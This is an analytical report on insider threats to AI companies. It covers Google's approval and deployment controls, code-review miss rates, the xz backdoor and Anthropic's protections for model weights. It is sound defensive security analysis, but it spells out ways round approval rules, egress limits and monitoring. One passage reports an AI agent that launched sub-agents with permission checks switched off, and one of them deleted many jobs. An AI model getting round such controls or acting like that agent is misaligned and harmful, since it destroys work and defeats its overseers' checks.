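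Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard unit in Massachusetts, shared classified documents in online chat groups until shortly before his arrest in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop, but they left his access in place and did not fully report what they saw to security officials.

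## Google's production systems: changes that need a second person

The NSA relied on its staff to follow the two-person rule, and inspectors repeatedly found rooms where staff were not following it. Google has built a similar rule into the software that runs its data centres, which usually blocks an engineer who tries to change a sensitive live system alone. Google (2019) presented part of this work as a defence against insider risk, which it defined to include outsiders using a stolen employee account.

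Google's engineers used to administer servers by logging in to them directly. Site reliability engineers could read or delete a service's data and run any program under its identity. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google reliability engineers, showed how the risk grows with the number of people who have this access. A healthy on-call rota needs about 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one is under 1.4% for a single team but over 75% for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is illustrative, but the risk from malice also grows with the number of people who can act alone.

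### One change, from desk to server

Suppose an engineer at Google wants a product to copy private data to a place she controls. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes four stages that her code would ordinarily go through.

The engineer first writes the change in Google's shared code repository. At least one other engineer must approve it, and the system's owners must agree to changes to their code. A separate build system turns the accepted source code into a program. The build system runs in an environment that employees cannot access, and it signs a record of the source, components and settings it used. If the engineer altered the finished program, it would no longer match the signature.

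Next, the program goes to Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines. Before starting it, Borg runs a check called Binary Authorization for Borg, which compares the program with a policy written by the service's owners. By default, both the code and its settings must have been reviewed, because changing a setting can redirect data as effectively as changing the code. If the program passes, Borg gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to read data from other services. The check applies even if the engineer has permission to deploy the program, and she cannot change the policy without another review. While the program is running, Google checks it against the policy at least once a day.

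She could instead try to send commands to a running program. Google's *How Google Protects Its Production Services*, last updated in June 2024, explains that most staff no longer have shell access, the ability to log in to a machine and type any command. They use safe proxies, programs that accept only certain commands and pass them on.

Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes the Tool Proxy, which can require a second person's approval before it runs an engineer's command. When an engineer asks it to shut down a live program, it logs the request, checks that she belongs to a permitted group and waits for approval from someone in a second group. Then it runs the command and sends her the result. Engineers can connect directly to the servers only in emergencies. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a program uses, can go through without approval.

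Google uses just-in-time access for jobs that need broader powers. The engineer gives a business reason, another authorised person approves the request, and the access usually expires in less than a day.

During an outage, an engineer can use break-glass access to run unreviewed code but must give a reason. The system keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Services that everything else depends on, such as those that manage identities, need a second person even for emergency access. Google makes one exception, in case it gets locked out of its systems. It keeps special login keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and one person can use them alone while the system records the whole session.

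| Where she acts | What stops her alone | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Another engineer must approve | A flaw the reviewer misses |
| Build | An altered program no longer matches its signature | An attack on the build system itself |
| Deployment | Borg refuses unreviewed code and settings | Code for services that have an exemption |
| Commands to live systems | The proxy waits for approval of risky commands | Misuse of commands that need no approval |
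| Just-in-time access | She needs a reason and an approver | A false reason that sounds plausible |
| Break-glass access | A second person, for the most critical services | Elsewhere, damage done before anyone reads the alert |

### The exception for machine-learning code

Services with no access to sensitive data can run under looser policies, and a few others have approved exceptions to these controls. Google also considers iterative development of machine-learning code poorly suited to human review before deployment. It uses other controls for that work but does not specify them.

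This exception matters more to an AI company than to most others, because researchers and engineers may change experimental training code many times a day and a reviewer would have trouble keeping up. Google runs its least protected programs on separate machines from those that handle user data. This protects users, but Google still accepts the risk that one program on the development machines could compromise another. Tian Keyu's former colleagues allege that sabotage took place at ByteDance on shared research machines of this general kind.

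Google's descriptions also refer to "most" staff and "many" services without giving percentages, so the extent of coverage is unclear. In *Privileged Access in Google Cloud*, updated in February 2025, Google states that its staff cannot access customer data without another person's approval, but the same page lists that approval as a condition only "if required by the tools". Google says that internal and independent auditors check its controls, but these documents contain no findings comparable to the Inspector General's report on the NSA.

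According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Google's Borg system launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week. That is about 6,600 a second, far too many for people to approve individually. A person reviews the code once, and software then checks every launch. The NSA's rule instead required two people to be present each time.

### Thirteen percent of outages

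Google's Zero Touch Prod programme is meant to stop people from changing live systems directly. Each change must come from automation, pass a software check in advance, or go through a logged emergency ("break-glass") route used by an engineer. Czapiński and Wolafka reported that the programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages in its scope.

To get this figure, Google's staff set criteria for which outages counted, applied them to a sample of its post-mortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest. The estimated savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the programme. Google built the tools, and the estimate relies on its own staff's judgements about what would have happened without them, not on a comparison of outage rates before and after. "Prevented or mitigated" also combines outages that would not have happened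 with those that would only have been less severe.

The 13% is only indirect evidence about malicious insiders, because a saboteur can study a safety check and choose a route around it, unlike an engineer who types the wrong cluster name by mistake. Some protections against accidents also do little against theft. For example, a check that stops engineers from shutting down a service while customers are using it would not hinder a thief who wants the service to stay up while she copies its data. A successful theft may also cause no outage and so never appear in the post-mortems.

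Other protections work regardless of motive. An engineer without shell access cannot use a shell to delete files, by mistake or on purpose, and a limit on how many servers can restart at once slows both a faulty script and a saboteur. The share of malicious acts that Zero Touch Prod would stop could therefore be higher or lower than 13%. The estimate is better evidence of why a company would pay for these controls, because accidents are frequent enough to justify the expense even if the company never catches an insider.

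### The arithmetic of a second person

The value of multi-party authorization depends on how often an approver lets a bad request through. Let c be the chance that the approver is an accomplice, and r the chance that an honest approver passes the request. An accomplice always approves. The approver is honest with probability 1 − c and then approves with probability r, so the attempt succeeds with probability

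c + (1 − c)r.

With c = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.21, so the control stops nearly four attempts in five. At these values, careless approval matters far more than collusion. Halving r would lower the chance of success to about 0.11, while eliminating collusion would lower it only to 0.20.

The formula assumes the approver is chosen at random, but a thief may be able to choose who approves. A thief who has recruited a teammate will send the request to that teammate, which makes c equal to 1. A thief without an accomplice can still learn which colleagues approve requests without reading them. The relevant r is then that of the most careless eligible person, not the team's average. A company could have software pick the approver at random, but the engineer it picks may not know enough about the system to judge the request.

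The formula also covers only one attempt. If refusals had no consequences and attempts were independent, three attempts with a 0.21 chance each would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Repeated refusals of access requests may look suspicious. But in code review, a deliberate flaw can pass for an honest mistake, and the author may only get a comment asking for a correction.

### What reviewers miss

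Experiments on code review suggest that 0.2 is optimistic for r. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws. One put sensitive information in an error message, and the other used MD5, an algorithm known for years to be breakable, to protect passwords. Some participants were told to look for security problems, while others received no special instructions.

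An earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), gave 146 developers a code change with one of two flaws. One was an SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and the other was a failure to check a quantity that a user had entered. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that one existed and let them look again.

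| Flaw | What reviewers knew | Missed it | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive error message | No security instructions | 32 of 33 | 0.97 |
| Outdated password protection | No security instructions | 26 of 33 | 0.79 |
| Unchecked quantity | No security instructions | 52 of 66 | 0.79 |
| Sensitive error message | Told to look for security problems | 22 of 41 | 0.54 |
| Outdated password protection | Told to look for security problems | 16 of 41 | 0.39 |
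| SQL injection | No security instructions | 28 of 80 | 0.35 |
| SQL injection | Warned, after a first miss, that a flaw existed | 15 of 80 | 0.19 |

Reviewers' miss rate fell to the assumed 0.2 only for the textbook flaw, and only after the researchers had told them that something was wrong. At r = 0.79, a bad change succeeds about four times in five. Collusion barely changes this, because a c of 0.01 can add at most one percentage point.

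These rates do not transfer directly to Google. The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, whereas a system's owner knows what its code is supposed to do. On the other hand, the planted flaws were ordinary, undisguised mistakes. A skilled insider would disguise the flaw and know what her colleagues tend to overlook.

Flaws also get past real reviewers in Google's own open-source work. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. They assembled the two groups for comparison, so the 42% of reviews in the sample that missed a defect is not an estimate of how often reviewers miss them.

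Adding reviewers is one remedy. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier work by Edmundson and colleagues, who warned that finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers, which makes manual review expensive. If each reviewer independently missed a flaw 79% of the time, it would take seven reviewers to bring the chance that all of them miss it below 20%. At 39%, the miss rate for the password flaw among reviewers told to think about security, two would be enough. Real reviewers are not independent, since people who do not know that MD5 is broken will all miss that flaw. Still, the comparison suggests that a company gains more by asking reviewers to look for security problems than by adding reviewers who are looking for something else. A checklist did not help further in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

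The value of r may be lower for access requests than for code changes. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book, that an approver can be more confident about one narrow command than about broad access to a system. They also recommend tying each request to a record such as a support ticket. Software can then verify that the requested data belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the engineer's claim.

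Fatigue and social pressure raise r. In the experiments, each person did a single review, but an approver at work may see hundreds of legitimate requests before a malicious one. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamps" and that an engineer may not want to refuse a manager or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. Neither measure would undo a theft, but a thief would have to worry about a second review.

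### How the xz attacker became the reviewer

The best-documented attack on a review process took place outside any company, in XZ Utils, free compression software used throughout Linux systems. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements to the project, which depended heavily on one maintainer, Lasse Collin. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) recounts how, in April 2022, another account complained about slow releases and pressured Collin. By December 2022, Jia Tan was merging changes into the project alone.

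More than a year later, on 22 January 2024, Jia Tan made the first change for a backdoor. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February, contained the backdoor. On 4 March, it was causing errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory, and Jia Tan altered the hidden files. Version 5.6.1 followed five days later. On 29 March, 67 days after the first change, Red Hat confirmed that its Fedora version of Linux had shipped the backdoor, according to the timeline in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025).

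The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data and changed the build scripts to extract it and link it into the program. The backdoor targeted the software that handles remote logins and would have let the attacker run commands without a password. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils.

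The case is weak evidence about r. The attacker had already gained the power to approve changes, so the final ones didn't have to get past an honest approver. It is better evidence that an attacker will spend years acquiring that power. At a company, the equivalent would be a recruit who does good work until he becomes the owner of an important system. A strict rule would still require somebody else to approve his changes, but colleagues tend to read a trusted expert's code less closely. *Wolves in the Repository* notes that such a contributor is hard to tell from an enthusiastic, honest one.

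*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring several reviewers and testing software in isolation before certifying it. Several reviewers would have removed Jia Tan's ability to act alone, but someone would still have had to ask what was in the test files. A signed build record would not have helped with that, because it proves which source files went into a program but not that they are safe. A build system would have signed the backdoored version too.

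Google is exposed to similar attacks through the outside software it uses. It checks that an imported change is appropriate, for instance that it is the latest version, but acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over each change made by external developers. Checking for the latest version would not have caught the xz attack, because the latest version was the compromised one. Participants in a July 2025 meeting on government software supply chains, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), wanted to know who had developed and supplied their software. In the xz case, the name "Jia Tan" was presumably a pseudonym. An employer knows more about who its engineers are, unless it has hired an impostor.

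### The engineers' case against heavy approval

Engineers have good reasons to dislike these controls, most obviously the wait for approval. Suppose 300 engineers each make four requests a day, and each request takes a colleague five minutes. Approvals would then take 100 hours a day, the working time of about 12 people, without counting the time engineers spend waiting or the interruptions to their colleagues. This example shows why Google lets safe commands through without approval.

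Waiting is more serious during an outage, when the approver may be asleep or the approval system may have failed. Czapiński and Wolafka describe several fallbacks. An engineer first contacts the team that runs the approval service, or asks to act alone and gives a written reason, which should alert security staff. If the proxy is down, she can request temporary membership of the group with direct access. Each fallback restores some of the access that the company was trying to remove, so a saboteur might cause an outage to get it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want companies to restrict the emergency route to a few people and watch it closely. They also want teams to test it regularly to make sure it will work in an emergency.

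Some engineers also need direct access because they cannot predict which commands will reveal a fault. Google found that logging in to machines was useful for teaching, debugging and recovering from unexpected disasters. It replaced routine logins with narrow tools and let a few low-level infrastructure teams keep shell access, with another person's approval. According to Google's book, users may resist proxies, which cost money to maintain and can become a single point of failure.

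Stricter isolation also uses computing power. Running untrusted code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the code can reach, can cut efficiency by 10% or more. For a company that spends billions on chips, this loss could be a stronger objection than the demand on engineers' time.

Google's experience suggests introducing the rules early. Google first ran its deployment check in a mode that only reported violations, but Lees and Chuvakin write that operations staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually start with the rules enforced. An AI company that waits until it has thousands of engineers and hundreds of exceptions will find the change harder.

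### Why Ding could still copy documents

Linwei Ding worked at Google while many of these controls were in place, but they barely applied to what he did. He copied the contents of documents that he had permission to read, and nobody had to approve that because the controls guard production systems. He did not change a live system, deploy code or need emergency access.

Google lets its engineers read source code widely, which Barrett and colleagues argue helps them learn and fix problems outside their own teams. Broad access also makes it harder to write bad code unnoticed, so restricting it could make sabotage easier even as it makes theft harder. Barrett and colleagues recommend classifying material by sensitivity and giving no one permanent access to the most sensitive. Chip designs and cluster software could reasonably belong in that class.

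Google is now trying to extend its controls to reading. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow each action on each document, based on the person's job, current assignments and recent behaviour. Fixed rules set a minimum, and an AI system looks for unusual activity. The system can ask a person to explain a request, touch a security key or get approval from the document's owner, or it can cut off access. In one example, a user opens 500% more files than colleagues. In another, someone who emails data to a personal account has to give a reason, which the system checks against the document's contents.

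Ding might have avoided an alert based on volume, because the thousand or so files in the later indictment, spread over about a year, come to roughly four per working day. The destination of his uploads, his personal account, was more revealing. His TPU documents might also have stood out if his assignments concerned only GPUs. The system would have had to read content well to recognise text that he had pasted into Apple Notes and saved as new PDFs, which Google's earlier software failed to do.

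In *Going Beyond Zero*, a Google announcement from July, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) say that early internal deployments have improved detection of access abuse and protection of intellectual property. They give no detection or false positive rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Google's published minimum for model weights is less strict than its rule for customer data. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons. That level adds measures such as a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks to RAND's SL2. Measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone appear only at level 3, which Google recommends once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and the framework lists them only as measures that level "may include".

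The framework cites harm to innovation as a reason not to recommend stronger security. It also notes that Google's security may commonly exceed these minimums, and weights stored on well-protected production services may already need a second person's approval. But Google has had the technology to require that approval for years, so the delay until level 3 reflects a judgement about cost and risk more than a technical obstacle.

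## Anthropic's protection of model weights: approval rules and limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has required a second person's approval for access to model weights since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Google's published safety framework suggests such approval only at a fairly advanced stage of AI progress. However, the ASL-3 standard did not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights, those who can access the systems that process them.

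ASL-3 is a standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic applied the standard to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone who ran stolen weights on other machines would avoid the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own service.

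### Approval for each request

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This combines multi-party authorization with just-in-time access. As at Google, its value depends mainly on how often an honest approver grants a bad request.

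Engineers can also reach model weights by changing the code that runs alongside them, so Anthropic tightened its code review. In 2025 it required extra reviews for "some changes" to the most sensitive code and used Claude to help review routine changes. By February 2026, people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and a Claude model checked whether each change did what its author said. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that month that this review covered the large majority of non-trivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. The remaining research code would be easier for a saboteur to exploit because it doesn't require review.

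The February report lists ten notable controls on weights. Several of them work much better against a thief with a stolen password than against an engineer using their own account.

| Control | Effect on an engineer misusing their own access |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow a network copy |
| Second person's approval | Forces the engineer to deceive or recruit a colleague |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Blocks unusual copying tools, but not the tools the job requires |
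| Physical security keys | Little, because the engineer has one |
| Only approved devices can connect | Little, because the engineer has one |
| Weights cannot go to outside cloud storage | Blocks a direct copy to a personal account |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Little, because the engineer can log in again |
| Separate network zones | Confine the engineer to the zones the job requires |
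| Central monitoring | May flag unusual behaviour |
| Sensitive operations only from approved networks | Little, unless the engineer works from elsewhere |

Linwei Ding had a valid account and a registered laptop at Google, so the four controls marked "little" would not have hindered him. A block on outside storage like Anthropic's might have stopped his uploads, but Anthropic describes its block as protecting weights, not design documents.

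Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. As of October 2024, it planned to include fake model weights among them. Decoys produce few false alarms, but an engineer who knows the storage system well may recognise them.

In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. In August 2026 it published the same ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists. Anthropic did not say which six. The secrecy is reasonable because publishing a weakness could help a thief, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

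### Nine days to copy a terabyte

Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of the new controls. They are useful only because model weights are so large, and the delay they cause is easy to calculate.

If a model has N weights of b bytes each, and data can leave at r bits per second, a complete copy takes

t = 8Nb / r seconds,

because a byte is eight bits. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table compares that model with a version compressed to half a byte per weight and with a smaller model of 100 billion weights.

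| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte | Compressed to 0.5 terabytes | Smaller model, 0.1 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9.3 days |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data gives defenders more time to notice a theft, but without monitoring it only delays the thief. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance each day of catching a transfer in progress. A thief who needs t days then finishes with probability 0.8 to the power t, which is about 98% for a copy that takes 2.2 hours and 13% for one that takes 9.3 days.

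The right limit therefore depends on how quickly the company notices a theft. Google caught Ding's last upload within six days, which would be fast enough to interrupt a nine-day copy. xAI says it took 17 days to find Xuechen Li's alleged copying. To make a one-terabyte theft take longer than that, a company would have to limit outgoing data to less than about 5.4 megabits per second.

Anthropic has said its weights fill several terabytes, which lengthens these times, but it has not published its limit. In May 2025, it called the controls "preliminary" and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time". Setting a limit had already helped Anthropic by forcing it to learn how data leaves its systems.

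### Compression, busy networks and disks

A thief does not need an exact copy. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one halves the transfer time and often reduces the model's ability only a little. In the example above, this raises the thief's chance of finishing from 13% to 36%. The thief could also steal a smaller model instead, which may be only slightly less capable than the largest one.

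The limit on outgoing data must apply to the whole protected network. If a company caps each of 100 servers at 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them can still send out a gigabit per second in total. Network engineers can presumably change the limit, so raising it should also require a second person's approval.

A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. Suppose a cluster produces a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, or 32 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second would block most of that output. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of the output would need about 289 days to move a terabyte, but an alarm based on volume alone would probably miss such a slow theft.

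Legitimate bulk transfers are easier to exploit. A company that releases a model through several cloud providers has to send complete copies to many data centres, and these transfers need an exemption from the limit on transfer speed. An engineer who can add a destination could have the company's own software deliver the weights there. Keeping a fixed list of destinations and requiring a second person to approve any addition would protect against this better than lowering the limit.

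Data carried out on physical media does not cross the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a technician who replaces failed disks has a reason to carry storage out of a data centre. Encrypting the disks helps if the technician cannot get the key. Edward Snowden took his files out of the NSA on portable media, so an AI company that limits outgoing traffic also needs to control its ports and drives.

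### Which engineers the promise covered

Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its ASL-3 security standard covered attacks by internal employees, as well as by criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage teams. But a footnote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May, excluded some employees from that coverage.

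Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insider risk, which comes from people without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". The promise excluded sophisticated insider risk, which comes from people who have standing access to those systems or "can request time-limited access". It also excluded insiders whom a state has compromised.

Insiders are classed here as "sophisticated" or "basic" by their access, regardless of skill. A new technician with root access to an inference server counts as sophisticated, even if a basic insider on the billing team is a much better hacker.

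| Engineer | Category under the May 2025 wording |
|---|---|
| Office IT or billing engineer with no route to the servers | Basic |
| Reliability engineer who can log in to inference servers | Sophisticated |
| Administrator with root on training machines | Sophisticated |
| Engineer with no access today who may request it for a task | Sophisticated |
| Product engineer who can deploy code to inference servers but not log in | Unclear, because Anthropic did not define "access" |
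| Maintainer of a library that inference servers load automatically | Probably basic, although the code runs beside the weights |

The hypothetical company has forty people on its permission list, sixty server administrators and 300 engineers who can deploy code. The promise does not cover the first two groups, or the engineers if deploying code counts as access. The employees it still covers would first have to break into a system, as an outside hacker would, though they would have a head start.

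Anthropic's approval rule works mainly against employees who can request access, since only they have to ask for approval. Anthropic's promise of protection excludes these employees, but the rule can still make theft harder for them.

### A narrower promise, days before the launch

Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic's security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it covered a reliability engineer who stole weights out of greed with no government involved. On 14 May, Anthropic relaxed the standard so that it no longer covered such an engineer, and called the change "a minor revision". Eight days later, on 22 May, it released Opus 4 and announced that it met the standard.

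The wording supports this criticism. The short edit removed from the standard the insiders with the best opportunity to steal weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A standard that Anthropic could not meet might therefore have delayed Opus 4, but the text does not establish whether avoiding a delay was the motive for the edit.

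Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that reliably defeats the filters, than from theft. It also argued that the employees who could steal a model were too few to significantly affect the risk.

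The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, since anyone with an account can try to find one. The argument from small numbers is weaker, because having few potential thieves lowers the chance of a theft but not the damage from one. If one employee posts the weights online, everyone gets a model without safeguards. The company can patch a jailbreak, but it cannot take back the weights. To show that the overall risk is negligible, Anthropic would need an estimate of how often employees who could steal the weights turn malicious, and the changelog contains none.

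Nine months later, Anthropic gave a different reason for the same exclusion. It wrote in the February 2026 risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The two reasons are compatible, but the second is more candid and implies that Anthropic should be working on the protection rather than treating it as unnecessary. Anthropic kept the exclusion in August 2026.

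### Do a cloud provider's executives count as insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, companies that also develop AI models. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this broke the company's promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reasoned in four steps:

- Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for its cloud providers.
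- Claude is available in many ordinary cloud regions, so its weights must be on machines in many ordinary data centres.
- A senior executive at a provider could order an espionage team to take the weights and give it almost unlimited physical access to those machines.
- A competent team with that access could extract the weights from memory.

Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He criticized Anthropic for promising more than it delivered, but did not call its choice especially reckless.

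Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 exclusion put the scenario out of scope. He understood an insider to be anyone with authorised access, including people at a partner company, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI capability.

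The wording gives each side some support. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by what they can access, without mentioning their employer. Elsewhere in the ASL-3 report it required partners to have "insider threat protections", so it sometimes used "insider" for other companies' staff. But it attached the definition to the phrase "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an Amazon executive. A team that steals weights on that executive's orders is also a corporate espionage team in the ordinary sense, which Anthropic had put in scope.

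Habryka's reading is more natural for executives and the teams they might send. Karnofsky's works better for a cloud technician who maintains the servers every day and decides to steal from them, because that person differs from an Anthropic administrator only in who employs them. The disagreement affects how many people the promise excludes. Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that most readers would assume. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. But the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which more people have.

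It is harder to establish that Anthropic broke its promise. Habryka inferred the state of the data centres from public lists of cloud regions and had not inspected their defences. Outsiders cannot check Clinton's assurance either. The text shows that Anthropic did not clearly exclude its cloud providers, but it does not show that a provider's team could have taken the weights.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by access and does not specify whether partners' staff count. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that new computing capacity came from providers with uneven security and gave attackers more places to try.

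### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Confidential computing could make the question of cloud staff less important. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator with root access can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing uses chips that seal a program's memory off from the rest of the machine, usually by encrypting it.

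The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key elsewhere. When a server starts, its chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signs it with a secret built into the chip. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, the service sends the key into the sealed area, where the server's administrators cannot read it.

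| Role | Does the company still have to trust this person with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Cloud administrator who runs the host machine | Mostly not |
| Storage or backup engineer | No, without the key |
| Engineer who writes code for the sealed area | Yes, although others can review the code first |
| Engineer who controls the list of approved software | Yes, unless changes need a second person |
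| Technician who can handle the hardware | Partly |

In the earlier example, an inference server updates its logging library every night. If the library were inside the sealed area, a new version would change the fingerprint and the key service would not release the key. The engineer who maintains the library could therefore no longer run code beside the weights without approval. But if reviewers approved a version with a hidden flaw, the chip would protect it just as it would protect a sound version.

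Physical access remains a weakness. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets from sealed areas on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker must attach a device to the server's memory, which an outside hacker cannot do but a data-centre technician might. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such attacks.

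Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference, which means running a model using confidential computing. Habryka wrote that most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and he took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's providers did not fully follow them. The ten controls in the February 2026 report do not include confidential computing, though Anthropic did not present them as a complete list.

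### Anthropic's plans for insiders

In July 2026 Anthropic set out recommendations for the whole industry to follow once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Developers should then be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use AI to do much more catastrophic damage. The restrictions should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This is far stricter than the ASL-3 standard, but Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following such recommendations on its own.

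Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. Its industry-wide recommendation on malicious insiders therefore already applies, but its latest published security standard excludes many of those insiders.

Anthropic's own plans are more modest. By 1 January 2027 it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and other AI systems. It has also set a July 2027 target for most of a long list of security improvements. In October 2026 it added goals for physical security, because it is building data centres and running more machines without a cloud provider's software.

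The company is also testing isolated networks, which would make limits on outgoing data much less important. In May it doubted that these networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. It put less effort into the physical security that such networks would need. Another prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal some kinds of tampering and perhaps stolen data hidden in the answers.

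An incident in April 2026 illustrates why approval for access to weights is not enough. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They could use the models but took no weights. The route had been open for weeks when Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip. The company contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

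In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use and noticed the deletion only because the jobs were gone, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company believes this was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. A saboteur could have caused the same damage without requesting access to any weights. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

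Anthropic has also begun to limit who can read about its weaknesses. Since July 2026 it has promised the complete risk report to at least 200 employees instead of all ordinary staff, partly because the company has grown so much. But it still shares its unredacted security plans with every full-time employee, including any who might want to get around them.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI described similar controls a year before Anthropic's launch. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a June 2024 post, it wrote that access to storage holding sensitive weights required approval from more than one person. It also let traffic leave its research environment only for listed internet addresses. Anthropic instead limits how fast data can leave, and a company could use both controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security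 for more capable models but does not separate insiders by their access as Anthropic does.

Google DeepMind works under Google's framework, which recommends background checks first and suggests a second person's approval only at a later stage. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta planned to let only a core research team access high-risk models. That wording leaves unclear whether the engineers who run the team's machines would also have access.

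Of these four companies, Anthropic is the most explicit about which insiders it does not claim to stop. This candour is not necessarily evidence of worse security, because the others may be no better protected. If a company never defines "insider", readers cannot tell whether it has narrowed the range of insiders it tries to stop.

### What the law requires

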